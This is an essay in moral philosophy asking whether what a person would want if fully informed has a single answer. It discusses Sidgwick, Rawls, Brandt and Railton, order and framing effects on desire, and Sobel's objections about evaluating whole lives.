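# Whether there is one answer to what a person would want if fully informed

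## What a person would want if fully informed

A person's good, or well-being, is how well her life goes for her, as distinct from how admirable it is or how useful it is to others. A full-information theory of well-being is the view that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts. The hypothetical version of her who knows them is her informed self. As Norlin (1995) put it in a review, she has to comprehend her situation and the various ways her life might go both intellectually and imaginatively, which takes more than being able to recite the facts. Loeb (1995) called such theories "enormously popular", and philosophers still argue over them, as in Zhuang's (2025) *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

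A person could learn the same facts in many different orders and in different ways, from statistics or from films, by hearing about a way of life or by living it. If she would end up with the same desires every time, there is one answer to what she would want if fully informed. Otherwise there are several answers, or none, and a philosopher who defines her good by what she would want needs to explain how the definition still works.

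### From actual to informed desires

On the simplest desire-based theory, a person's good consists in getting what she wants. Part of the theory's appeal, as Heathwood (2014) explained in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, is that it is hard to see how we could benefit someone by giving her things that don't interest her and never will. But people can want things out of ignorance. In Heathwood's example, someone craves a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. The simplest theory implies that the pie is good for him because he wants it.

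The usual repair is to ask what he would want if he knew what the pie would do to him. Information can also add desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagined having no wish to eat pineapple although he would love it once he tasted it, and concluded that his present indifference does not show that the fruit would do him no good. His reason for preferring informed desires is that they respond to what an option would really be like, where actual desires often respond to a mistaken picture of it. (Heathwood himself doubts that the repair is needed, since eating the pie would frustrate plenty of the person's other desires, such as the desire not to feel sick.)

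### Four versions

The classic statement is in Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (7th ed., 1907). On Sidgwick's formula, a man's good on the whole is what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. He required imagination as well as foresight because knowledge alone often fails to move people. A man drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him, for example, because he has not felt the bad effects in advance. Every course has to be considered because some kinds of conduct change what a man wants. Someone who sinks into "the life of a contented pig" may never regret it, but that is little evidence that the life is good for him.

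Sidgwick called the outcome a "hypothetical composition of impulsive forces" and spoke of a "resultant desire". The image comes from mechanics, where several forces on a body combine into exactly one resultant, whichever force one adds first. It is a strong assumption that desires combine in the same way. Sidgwick thought the formula intelligible and admissible, but found it closer to common sense to define a person's good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

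Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, adapted the formula to whole plans of life. Principles of rational choice, such as taking effective means, rule out many plans but leave what he called a maximal class. Each plan in this class is better than every plan outside it, and no plan in it is better or worse than another. A person's rational plan is the one in this class that he would choose with "full deliberative rationality", meaning with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. This plan determines his good. In a footnote, Rawls assumed "for simplicity" that there is one and only one plan the person would choose, and not several between which he would be indifferent.

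The simplification does no harm if the person would be indifferent between the leftover plans. It matters much more if he would firmly choose different plans depending on how he learned the facts. By then Rawls has already applied the principles of rational choice, so only the hypothetical choice is left to select a plan.

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), reads most like a set of instructions. He called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy, though it involves no therapist. He proposed talking about what a person rationally desires instead of what is good. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* lays out the definition, in order, roughly as follows.

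1. Take something that the person wants for its own sake, and not as a means to something else.
2. Assemble the available facts and logic that bear on that desire. Brandt did not ask for omniscience: as Murphy (1999) pointed out, Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, while Brandt requires only "established facts".
3. Have the person represent this information to himself repeatedly, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time.
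4. Keep every other influence out, including anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation.
5. Find out whether the desire would survive. If it would not, it is irrational.

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) retold one of Brandt's examples, in which a Harvard professor is weighing a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy, taking for granted that there is something he would prefer. One of Sennett's criticisms was that Brandt tests only how a person's desires respond to the facts, so a compulsive eater's craving would count as rational if no facts could change it.

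James Griffin observed, in a passage Heathwood quotes, that caviar is an acquired taste. A fully informed Griffin might want caviar for himself, but giving it to the actual Griffin, whose palate is untrained, would not benefit him. Peter Railton's answer, in "Facts and Values" and *Moral Realism* (both 1986), was to treat the informed self as an adviser who considers the actual person's situation instead of his own. An individual's good, in Railton's words, is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and without errors of thinking or lapses in choosing means to his ends.

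On this advice version, one imagines the actual person with full information and no mistakes, and asks what this informed self would want the actual person to want, given the actual person's circumstances, not what he would want for himself. The informed Griffin keeps his taste for caviar but recommends something else to the actual Griffin, whose palate is limited. Critics have asked what guarantees the adviser's good will, since, as Heathwood remarked, he might feel only disdain for his ignorant counterpart. The change makes little difference to the question of whether there is a single answer. Railton's phrase "would want himself to want" has the same singular form as Sidgwick's "would now desire", with one more layer of wanting.

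### The hidden assumption

All four definitions presuppose a function that takes a person *p* and all the relevant facts *F* and gives exactly one set of desires, *W*(*p*, *F*). That set may be large and may rank thousands of possible lives.

People do not take in a totality of facts at a stroke, however. They take it in by some route, meaning one complete way of becoming fully informed, including the order, the wording and the manner of learning. Strictly, then, the output is *W*(*p*, *F*, *r*), with *r* for the route. Some routes are obviously no good. Brainwashing can leave a person with true beliefs and strange desires, and so can a blow to the head. Call a route admissible if the theory accepts it as a proper way of becoming informed. To drop *r* from the formula, a full-information theorist needs it to be true that

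*W*(*p*, *F*, *r*) = *W*(*p*, *F*, *s*) for any two admissible routes *r* and *s*.

Convergence across routes means that a person ends up with the same desires whichever admissible route she takes to being fully informed. Rawls comes close to stating this in a footnote, but Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton don't give it a separate clause in their definitions.

A failure of the equality would trouble these theorists more than it would trouble philosophers who think that some things are good for people whatever they want. Sobel discusses an analogy of David Enoch's that shows why. If two watches show different times, at least one is wrong, because the time does not depend on either. Someone who believes in desire-independent goods can likewise say that when two informed selves disagree, at least one is mistaken. Full-information theorists cannot say this, because on their view the informed self's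 desires make things good for the person rather than merely detecting what was already good. Railton describes a procedure instead of describing a good life directly, and he identifies the person's good with whatever the procedure produces. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that unless the procedure has a determinate outcome, Railton has not said what well-being is.

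### How the answer could fail to be unique

An order effect is a difference in a person's resulting attitudes that comes only from the sequence in which they met the same items. In ordinary life, chance often determines what a person meets and when. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives an example in which you happen to meet Suzy, who admires the Stoics, go with her to Delaware for her medical training, and end up reading Seneca and befriending libertarians. A fully informed self would eventually read everything and meet everyone, but its attitudes might still depend on having read Seneca first. Sobel describes careful ice cream testers who vary the order of the flavours so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the verdict on whichever comes first. The testers can discount the toothpaste because it interferes with the taste, but it is less clear what would count as interference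 when a person is judging a philosophy of life.

What a fully informed person would want could also depend on how the facts are worded or pictured. A difference in attitude that comes only from how the same fact is presented is called a framing effect. Brandt's requirement that the person represent the facts vividly leaves open which vivid representation to use, and Velleman based an objection to Brandt on this.

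What a fully informed person would want may also depend on how she learns the facts. Shemmer observed that to choose between two films you need to know how each would affect you, and that only someone who has seen them knows that. But an experience can change a person as well as inform her. Carlsmith imagined a machine that produces bliss, and supposed that people who regularly spend time in it come to see that time as the highest good. Someone who now cares about other things, and has only read an accurate report on the machine, may not want to use it. Both the users and the reader have a claim to be informed about the machine, but they want opposite things.

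A person may also want something and wish she did not, or have two ambitions that she cannot fulfill in one life. Carlsmith doubted that information would settle such conflicts. He argued that if what we know now cannot settle which of two things wanted for their own sake to put first, knowing the rest will not settle it either. This argument relies on Hume's view that facts alone do not determine ends, and those who reject that view need not accept it. Shemmer described an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts allow but do not require, so another informed self with the same facts might never convert.

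Last, the hypothetical may be too vague to have one outcome. Carlsmith compares it to "If I were an egg, would I be rotten?", which has no answer because the kind of egg isn't specified. He suspected that "if I had full information" has a similar problem, because a being who held all the facts would need a mind vastly larger than a human one, and many different minds of that size might equally count as having grown out of the same person's. The advice version is incomplete in a further way, since Shemmer pointed out that the informed self must adjust her own desires to suit the actual person, and Railton does not say by what standard.

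### Ignorance, ties and different people

Non-uniqueness is easy to confuse with several more ordinary situations, including ignorance. Suppose that every admissible route would leave Brandt's professor wanting Los Angeles, but he has not looked into the matter and does not know this. There is one answer to what he would want, and he is ignorant of it. Rawls allowed for such ignorance when he wrote that we often do not know which plan is rational for us and can only form a reasonable belief, or guess. A full-information theory can tolerate any amount of ignorance, because its defenders set out to say what a person's good consists in and did not claim that he could find it out.

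If every route would instead leave him indifferent between the two posts, the answer is that they tie. Rosati (1995), a critic of these theories, took for granted that they allow for "several lives that may tie for best", and Shemmer likewise saw no reason to expect a theory to choose between states of affairs that are all good for the person. One mark of a genuine tie is that a small bonus breaks it. If the Los Angeles post came with a slightly better office, the professor should prefer to go.

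The troublesome case is different from both. Suppose he would firmly want to move if he spent a month in Los Angeles and then read the figures on research funding, but would just as firmly want to stay at Harvard if he read the figures first and then spent the month there. Suppose also that both routes are admissible and the theory favours neither. Then what he would want if fully informed is indeterminate, meaning there is no fact to discover. More research would not help him, and the better office might not either, since he could turn it down without hesitation if he had read the figures first. Other questions about his good could still have answers. If he has the cherry allergy and every route would lead him to refuse the pie, a theorist can say that refusing it is good for him, which is the idea behind supervaluation.

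Whether one person would want the same thing by every route to full information is a separate question from whether different people would want the same things. A full-information theory can allow that the professor would want to leave while an equally well-informed colleague would want to stay. Rawls expected such differences, because he held that rational plans vary with people's endowments and circumstances and that different people find happiness in doing different things. Convergence across persons, the hypothesis that different people would have the same desires once fully informed or fully rational, is much more ambitious, and a theory of one person's good does not depend on it. Agreement between people would also not establish convergence across routes. Members of a faculty who read the same books in the same order might agree about everything, even though each would have come to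 want something else after reading them in the reverse order.

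## How the order and wording of information could change the answer

Brandt's professor, weighing Harvard against Los Angeles, ought to know what his commute would be like. Suppose it would take 45 minutes each way, which over 220 working days comes to 330 hours, or nearly 14 full days a year in a car. He could think of the drive as 45 minutes or as two weeks, and he could picture the brake lights in front of him or an uninterrupted audiobook. All of these are accurate ways to think about the same drive, but the thought of two weeks in a car might well put him off moving when the thought of the audiobook would not.

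Velleman's objection to Brandt concerns the difference between a fact and how a person thinks of it. Carlsmith's separate worry about the order in which people learn things would remain even if every fact could be worded in only one way.

### One fact, many representations

Brandt has the person assemble facts in the form of propositions. A proposition is what a sentence states, and different sentences can state the same one. Two sentences can also state slightly different propositions that imply each other, such as "ninety in a hundred patients survive the operation" and "ten in a hundred die". A complete list of propositions therefore doesn't settle how the person will think of each one.

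A reconstruction of the objection needs five premises.

1. A fact changes what a person wants, in the way Brandt intends, only if she represents it to herself somehow, whether in a sentence, a figure, a picture or a remembered feeling.
2. A fact has more than one accurate representation.
3. Accurate representations of the same fact can affect her desires differently.
4. Facts and logic do not single out one representation as the right one to use.
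5. Any standard that does single one out rests on a judgement about what deserves her attention, and that is a value judgement.

If facts and logic don't settle how to represent the information, Brandt's instructions do not produce a single answer. He could add an instruction about which representation to use, but choosing it would require a value judgement, so the procedure would no longer be the "value-free reflection" he had offered.

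Hardly anyone would dispute that a fact must be represented in a person's mind before it can affect what they want. The theory of motivation also gives some support to the claim that different representations move people differently. Sidgwick's champagne drinker, for example, knows that the wine will disagree with him and drinks it anyway. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu has a general principle for such cases, which Miyazono states in a commentary under the name "Amplification by Vividness". According to this principle, a desire's effects grow in proportion to how vividly we perceive or imagine the things we associate with its object. Sinhababu uses it to explain procrastination, weakness of will, and the fear people feel on a glass walkway over a canyon even though they know it is safe.

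Taken literally, the principle implies that vividness can reverse a choice without changing any underlying desire. Suppose the professor's wish for the intellectual company at Harvard has a strength of 3 and his wish for a garden in Los Angeles has a strength of 2. If he imagines both equally vividly, he chooses Harvard. If he imagines the garden twice as vividly, its effect doubles to 4, and he moves to Los Angeles. A defender of Brandt could reply that the desires stayed the same and that the professor should imagine both options equally vividly, but it is hard to say what that would involve. He can picture a garden in detail, but intellectual company consists of years of conversation, and any picture of it, such as two people at a blackboard, leaves out nearly everything he cares about.

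*Two kinds of imaginative vividness* argues that philosophers should retire the general notion of vividness, because no single notion explains both what imagination can teach us and why we sometimes respond emotionally to what we imagine. On its account, a vivid mental image accurately imitates perception, but only in some features and to a certain degree. Brandt's phrase "ideally vivid" would then need clarifying. If it means perceptually accurate, someone still has to decide which features of the drive to get right, such as the heat in the car or the view of the hills. If it means emotionally gripping, the professor is choosing representations by their effect on his feelings, and two equally gripping ones may lead him to want opposite things.

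Brandt's test of which facts are relevant has a similar gap. By Velleman's account, the person has to represent every item of information that "stands to exert a specific effect on his desires". But an item may have an effect in one form and none in another. If the professor is unmoved by the commute described as 45 minutes but changes his mind when it is described as a fortnight, the test doesn't settle whether the length of the commute is relevant. A theorist could count a fact as relevant if it would have an effect in any accurate form. That would make the length of the commute relevant, but it would not determine how the professor should think about it.

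Brandt wanted the test to depend on what would really happen to a desire. He wrote that he had explained cognitive psychotherapy so as to "keep some touch with reality", and he counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that "would" still describes a hypothetical case. The hypothetical is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which information the person repeats. The professor's desire to move might fade if he kept reminding himself of the fortnight but survive if he kept reminding himself of the audiobook.

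The easiest premise to resist is that choosing among representations takes a value judgement, since some ways of choosing look neutral, such as taking the shortest wording or the most common one. But the shortest wording has no obvious connection to the person's good, so a theorist who picked it would need a reason for giving authority to the desires it produces. The most natural reason is that a good representation gives the commute its due weight, but "due weight" means the weight the commute deserves in the professor's life, which the theory was supposed to work out. Shemmer finds the same kind of circularity in a possible repair to the advice version, which requires the informed self to be benevolent towards the actual self. Being benevolent to someone means intending to promote her well-being, which is what the theory was meant to define.

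Brandt could also admit that his procedure relies on some values and keep it anyway. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book on rationality and the self, finds several such values in the procedure, which ranks the cognitive above the intuitive and emotional, and self-scrutiny above spontaneous self-expression. The chapter argues that this is unobjectionable because rational dialogue is impossible without that much commitment to values. This seems a fair defence of asking people to think carefully, because a professor can value careful thought without taking a side on Los Angeles. It is less convincing as a defence of choosing the fortnight over the audiobook, since that choice might determine the answer.

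### Using every representation

A full-information theorist may answer that nobody has to choose one description. The informed self has all the time she needs, so she can consider the minutes, the fortnight, the brake lights and the audiobook. On this view, once she has considered a fact under every description, no single description determines her response to it.

A patient who has read only that ten in a hundred die might refuse an operation that he would have accepted on reading that ninety in a hundred survive. Once he has read both sentences and sees that each follows from the other, he can hardly accept the operation under one description and refuse it under the other, though whether real patients become consistent in this way is a question for experiments. But he could become consistent by either accepting or refusing. He may settle on refusing if the deaths stay at the front of his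 mind, or on accepting if the survivors do. These two informed versions of him would disagree, even though each is consistent and has used both descriptions.

The reply also leaves open how much to use each representation. The professor could think of the fortnight once and the audiobook a hundred times, or the reverse, and either way he would have used both. Giving each representation equal time would require a way to count them, and it is unclear whether "two weeks" and "fourteen days" count as one or two. If there are twenty gloomy ways to describe the drive and three cheerful ones, he would also spend most of his time on the gloomy ones. Splitting the time equally between gloomy and cheerful descriptions would avoid that, but it would mean sorting descriptions by how they make him feel and deciding that the two feelings deserve equal time.

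The supply of representations is also endless, because someone can always write another sentence or make another film. A theorist who has the informed self continue until further representations make no difference is assuming that her desires will settle, and this gives no reason to think they would settle in the same place if she had started with different representations. She also cannot hold all of them vividly in mind at once, so she will meet some before others. Even a theorist who gives her every representation therefore gets a single answer only if the order doesn't affect what she ends up wanting.

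### Learning the same things in a different order

Even with unlimited time, a person would have to learn and experience things in some order, and that order could affect what they end up wanting. Carlsmith (2021) called this possibility path dependence, which many philosophers who define value by idealized attitudes already acknowledge. He also doubted that it would help to skip the process and start with a self who has all the information, because several equally qualified selves might value different things.

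One reason to expect order not to matter is that it does not matter in the best-understood model of learning, Bayesian conditioning. Under this rule, a person who learns *A* replaces her probability for any hypothesis *H* with the probability she previously gave to *H* on the supposition that *A* is true. If she then learns *B*, she ends with

*P*(*H* | *A* and *B*) = *P*(*H* and *A* and *B*) / *P*(*A* and *B*).

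The right-hand side is the same if she learns *B* first, because "*A* and *B*" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "*B* and *A*".

Suppose the professor thinks it as likely as not that the Los Angeles department will keep its funding, so that the odds are 1 to 1. He then gets an encouraging letter from the dean, which is four times as likely if the funding is safe as if it is not, and reads a newspaper report of cuts, which is half as likely if the funding is safe. The letter takes the odds to 4 to 1 and the report brings them down to 2 to 1. If he reads the report first, the odds fall to 1 to 2 and then rise to 2 to 1. Either way he ends up two-thirds confident. (For simplicity, this treats the letter and the report as independent of each other once it is settled whether the funding is safe. Without that assumption the individual steps change, but the two orders still agree.)

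Even for beliefs, the guarantee covers only items that a person learns for certain, and the items have to be the same in both sequences. If the dean wrote because of the newspaper report, the timing of his letter is further evidence. Order can matter under Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, which also covers experiences that shift a probability without making anything certain. If one glimpse of a cloth in poor light sets the probability that it is green at 0.8, and another sets it at 0.3, the person ends with whichever probability the later glimpse set.

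To ask the same question about desires, let *A*(*x*) be the attitude that a person has after experience *A* if her attitude beforehand was *x*, and define *B*(*x*) in the same way. The order of the two experiences makes no difference when

*B*(*A*(*x*)) = *A*(*B*(*x*)).

Two operations commute if performing them in either order gives the same result. If every pair of experiences commutes, whatever the person's attitude beforehand, then the order of a longer series doesn't matter either, because swapping neighbours can turn any sequence into any other. Ten experiences have 3,628,800 possible orders, and full information would involve far more than ten. Updating beliefs by conditioning commutes because learning A and then B amounts to learning "A and B", which is equivalent to "B and A". No comparable rule guarantees that experiences will affect a person's desires in the same way whatever their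 order.

An invented example shows how they could fail to meet it. A number between 0 and 1 represents how much the professor wants to move. He starts at exactly 0.5, and will go if he ends above 0.5 and stay if he ends below it. Each experience moves his attitude 40% of the way from its current value to a target. Experience *A*, a weekend in Los Angeles, has a target of 1. Experience *B*, a long dinner with his Harvard colleagues, has a target of 0.

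| Order | Start | After the first experience | After both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* then *B* | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.42 | Stay |
| *B* then *A* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.58 | Move |

The professor has had the same weekend and dinner in both rows. The example is an illustration, not a finding about anyone's desires, although psychologists have modelled conditioning with rules of this kind.

The gap between the two results is 0.16, which is 0.4 × 0.4 × (1 − 0). Under this sort of rule, the gap is always the product of the two rates and the distance between the two targets, whatever the starting point. It vanishes only if one of the experiences has no effect or both have the same target. But a gap in attitude need not change the choice. If the professor had started at 0.9, he would have ended at about 0.56 by one order and 0.72 by the other, and would have chosen to move in either case. With weak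 experiences, then, order changes the choice only when the choice is close. If each experience instead shifted his attitude 90% of the way to its target, then starting from 0.5 he would end at about 0.1 or 0.9, firmly set on staying or on going depending on the order.

Under some other rules, order makes no difference. This is true if each experience adds or subtracts a fixed amount, or if the professor's attitude is the plain average of his starting point and the targets of everything he has experienced, which here is 0.5 in either order. If early experiences count for more than later ones, the effect of order reverses. With a rate of 40% for the first experience and 10% for the second, *A* then *B* ends at 0.63 and *B* then *A* at 0.37. Carlsmith's example of meeting Suzy seems closer to this case, since an early encounter shapes what a person makes of the later ones. A theorist who wants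 a single answer has to show that informed desires follow a rule under which order makes no difference, or that the differences it makes are too small to matter.

She could say instead that desires ought to follow such a rule, and that a professor whose desires do not is making a mistake. Beliefs have a standard that would support this charge, but on a desire-based theory it is much harder to find one for desires. Shemmer's account of how experience bears on preference helps to explain why. If a man learns that the gin in his glass is really petrol, his existing wish to stay alive gives him a reason to put it down. But suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, tries vanilla, and now prefers it. The taste caused the new preference, but Shemmer argues that the relation is merely causal unless the taste bears on something he already wanted. The discovery about the petrol works through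 a belief, so the rules for belief apply to it. There is no rule that the preference for vanilla, or the professor's 0.42, could have broken.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes Brandt's procedure in similar terms, arguing that he conflated conditioning, a psychological process, with rational deliberation. On this reading, cognitive psychotherapy tries to modify associations a person formed in childhood, partly by training her to better distinguish things she had run together. The chapter concludes that, at best, this separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. If that is right, the procedure is closer to retraining a habit than to drawing a conclusion, and there is no general reason to expect the same habit whatever the order of training. The repetition Brandt requires might, however, gradually remove some of the differences.

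A fully informed professor who had the dinner last would know that he stands at 0.42 and that the reverse order would have left him at 0.58. He might then discount the dinner and settle halfway between the two numbers. Or he might be glad that he saw his colleagues last, before it was too late. He could know that his desire depends on the order and still not know what to do about it.

### Informing a person or altering her

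The theorist can still say that some of an experience's effects on a person are not information. A weekend in Los Angeles teaches the professor what the city is like, and it may also leave him in a holiday mood. If his informed self could keep only what he learned, some order effects would disappear, but the theorist would need a way to distinguish what he learned from the weekend's other effects on him.

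Beliefs can sometimes be checked against a right answer that does not depend on who persuaded you. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a fiery orator convinces you that two plus two is five, and you have clearly gone astray. But when a speech changes what you want for its own sake, a full-information theorist has no independent right answer to compare the new desire with. Carlsmith also considered testing whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. An orator who could have convinced you of anything is a dubious influence. But most people who love their home town would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and we do not usually call that brainwashing. The test also misses any influence that takes people over because of its particular content.

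He then imagined a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods and no direct errors of logic. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you are dismayed to learn that it would convert you too. The question is whether your fully informed self would have read it. On one view the book is basically brainwashing, and on another it shows a way of life that really is more compelling. You would take the favourable view after reading it, but we would expect that whichever view is correct. Your present dismay does not show which is correct either, since you have not read the book.

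One could give the informed self an accurate summary of the novel and an accurate forecast of its effect on readers, instead of the novel itself. She would then know a lot about the book, but arguably not what it is like to see life as the book presents it, which some full-information theorists also want her to know. Carlsmith pointed out that such a forecast does not settle the question, because you can know for certain that you would become an egoist and still wonder whether you would have learned something or lost something.

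Even cases that look easier can be difficult for a full-information theorist. Shemmer imagined a gay man whose purported informed self has tried a heterosexual relationship and now feels disgust at the actual man's desires. Shemmer used the case to ask whether anyone could verify what the informed self reports about his experiences. The disgust also seems like something that happened to him rather than something he learned. The theorist may well share that reaction, but she would find it hard to justify, because the disgust came from an experience he had lacked, as the taste for vanilla did. If she excludes the disgust because such a desire would be bad for him, she is relying on an idea of his good that does not come from his informed desires.

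Carlsmith's bliss machine sharpens the difficulty. Its users change their minds about what matters because their brains receive such strong reward signals, which he stipulated are the same in kind as those people get from travel, fine cuisine or romantic love. If you knew that the machine would change your mind too, you might call the change an addiction, though one you would endorse once you had it. Or you might think that the users have discovered how good the experience is, and that you are missing it.

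The informed self may be unable to learn what the machine's bliss is like without its reward signals reshaping her desires. If she remembers the bliss but feels no pull towards it, a user will say she has forgotten the main thing about it. If she does feel the pull, a critic will say the machine has trained her to feel it. A theorist who excludes the machine from every admissible route to full information has to explain why its reward signals distort a person's desires when those of falling in love do not. A theorist who allows the machine has to accept that someone's good may depend on whether her informed self used it before or after falling in love.

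## Why comparing whole lives may leave no single informed verdict

The bliss machine and the novel that produces egoists are single experiences. People also have to choose between whole lives, and a life gradually changes whoever lives it. For example, a young woman, Ada, could become a nun, a trader or a mother of six. Her informed self has to know all three lives well enough to compare them before recommending one.

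In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that no way of getting to know the lives would leave a person able to compare them, and concluded that the full-information approach cannot work. In 2009 Sobel nevertheless defended the general idea of idealizing desires. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati asked whether a person who fully appreciated very different lives would have enough character left to prefer one of them.

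### What only experience can teach

John Stuart Mill thought that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who know both. Full-information theories grew partly out of this test and extend it to everything a person might want, so it matters what "knowing" an option involves.

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, showed that being fully informed about an option can take more than knowing facts about it. He might believe his more cultured friends when they tell him that opera would enrich his life, yet have no desire to go until he has heard some. Even hearing it may not be enough, because some tastes take education or training. Other options call for a change of character. Someone too shy to enjoy performing stand-up comedy, or too impatient to appreciate being a parent, might find it immensely rewarding after overcoming that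 trait.

Experiential information is knowledge of what something is like from the inside. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a special kind of information. David Lewis called the claim that it is irreducibly different from physical information "the Hypothesis of Phenomenal Information". Campbell (2006) took no side in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, a thesis that adapts Railton's theory, and allowed that experiential information might be physical information represented in a special way. The dispute makes little difference to Ada, because if she can get the special representation of motherhood only by being a mother, she still has to become one to be fully informed.

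A person can learn how long an opera lasts without changing at all. But an impatient person cannot learn what patient parenthood is like while she stays impatient, so learning this partly means becoming someone else. How she learns therefore affects both what she knows and who judges.

### Three ways to learn about a life

crazy88, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, and a co-author set out the two claims behind Sobel's argument. One is that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them. The other is that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Given these claims, Sobel considered what happens if the informed self learns about lives by report, if she lives them one after another and remembers them, and if she lives them with amnesia in between.

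If the informed Ada learned by report, she would read everything about the convent, including the nuns' diaries, without entering it. But if some lives must be experienced before anyone can evaluate them, she would still lack something relevant to whether to become a nun.

Anton Tupa rejected this step in his 2006 doctoral thesis on desire-satisfaction theories. He doubted that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense, and argued that someone with the right propositional knowledge could assess a life without adopting its viewpoint. This is plausible for some experiences: a doctor can know that a drug makes everything seem significant without everything seeming significant to her. If the informed Ada could know convent life in this way, she could judge every life from one viewpoint, her own.

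But part of what it is like to be a devout nun is that prayer seems worth getting up for at three in the morning. Ada might know that prayer seems this way to the nun and still find it pointless herself. A nun would say that Ada has missed the main thing about the life. Tupa could answer that Ada has missed nothing and simply has different values. Carlsmith's novel raised the same question, and Tupa's distinction between knowing and evaluating doesn't settle it, because the two sides disagree about where knowing ends and evaluating begins. Even if Tupa is right, Ada still has to read the reports in a particular order and wording.

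Suppose instead that the informed Ada lives the lives one after another and remembers each. She spends forty years as a trader and then enters the convent. A woman who had entered at eighteen would not know what she had given up or escaped, but the informed Ada does, so she experiences the convent as a retired trader. Campbell gives the example of a person whose possible lives all include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination would shock her the first time, but she would expect it in every later life. He rejects this version of the theory because it does not show her what the later lives would really be like.

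The order of the lives also affects how Ada experiences the later ones. She might find the convent a relief after the trading floor, but find the trading floor frivolous if the convent came first. Three lives have six possible orders, and in each one Ada lives only the first life as she would have in reality.

This problem is deeper than the one with the professor's weekend and dinner, where the order affected only his final attitude. Here the order changes the experiences themselves, since life in a convent is a different experience after a career in trading than before one. Two informed Adas who lived the lives in different orders would therefore have different information.

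Sobel thought amnesia was the most plausible way for the informed self to get the experience she needs. This self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next as if it were her first, and recovers all her memories at the end. Campbell compares this to a dream that the dreamer takes for reality and recalls vividly on waking.

When the memories return, the informed Ada remembers the convent as someone who also remembers trading and motherhood. Suddenly recalling devotion from that standpoint may be very different from feeling it, so she may be unable to evaluate the convent properly even though she has lived there.

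Sobel also worried that the process might drive Ada insane. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Ada to serve as a standard for her good would go mad. If the informed Ada stays sane, she may have experienced lives so much better that she judges the actual Ada better off dead, much as a person might judge her own life after an accident that severely damaged her mind. These two worries depend on guesses about how a human mind would cope with something no human has done. A theorist can give the informed Ada a sturdier mind, but each improvement makes her less like the actual Ada. The worry about recollection depends less on such guesses, because it comes from the requirement that one person end up with all the memories.

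### Verdicts that conflict

With amnesia, Ada might judge her lives at several moments. In the convent, she may be sure that the convent life is best, and on the trading floor she may be just as sure that the trading life is. Once all her memories are back, she may have a third opinion.

Sobel raised a related objection that he called "too many voices". What a person values changes over time, so there is an informed version of her for each time, and these versions may give conflicting advice. In Campbell's example, a theorist has to decide whether to inform a woman of fifty as she is now, as she was at twenty or as she was at five. If the theorist thinks that people judge best at the end of their lives, there is a different candidate for each way the rest of her life could go.

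crazy88 and the co-author consider three responses. Giving one moment the final say looks arbitrary, and the assumption that all the versions would agree needs a defence of its own. That leaves combining their views, which requires a rule for trading one off against another.

It is hard to see where a rule for combining the verdicts of a person's informed selves would come from. Suppose Ada's informed self at twenty gives trading a score of 10 and the convent 4, while her informed self at fifty gives trading 3 and the convent 8. Adding the scores puts trading ahead by 13 to 12. But nothing fixes the size of the unit each self uses to measure her desires. If we double the older Ada's scores, she still prefers the convent to trading by the same ratio, but the convent now wins by 20 to 16.

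Economists and philosophers meet this difficulty when they try to add up the welfare of different people. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard, who defends a nineteenth-century view, shared by Sidgwick, that the difficulty arises just as much within one person's life.

Voting would avoid the need for a common unit. crazy88 and the co-author, discussing how an AI might work out what a person would want, suggest a parliament of extrapolated versions of that person who vote and trade with one another. However, the votes can form a cycle. Suppose that Ada at twenty ranks the convent first, trading second and motherhood third. At thirty-five she ranks trading first, then motherhood, then the convent, and at fifty motherhood first, then the convent, then trading. Two of the three prefer the convent to trading, two prefer trading to motherhood, and two prefer motherhood to the convent. Whichever life the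 parliament picks, a majority would prefer another. Exchanging votes might break the deadlock, but the outcome could depend on the rules of exchange. crazy88 and the co-author grant that a parliament may be inadequate as an account of what value is, but recommend it as a reasonably accurate way to find out what a person values.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, began with cases where trusting the last judgement works. For example, he would be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers, and the later desire seems to be an improvement.

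But the next piece of information may overturn a judgement that improved on the previous one. If Loeb then learned that lifeguards sleep much better than philosophers, he might want the job again, and reading about skin cancer might change his mind once more. A full-information theory therefore needs the information to end, or at least a point after which nothing new would change his mind. Loeb objected that stopping at the science of the person's own day would make a person's good implausibly relative. A diet could be good for a man in 1900 and bad for a man with the same body a century later, merely because nutritionists had learned more.

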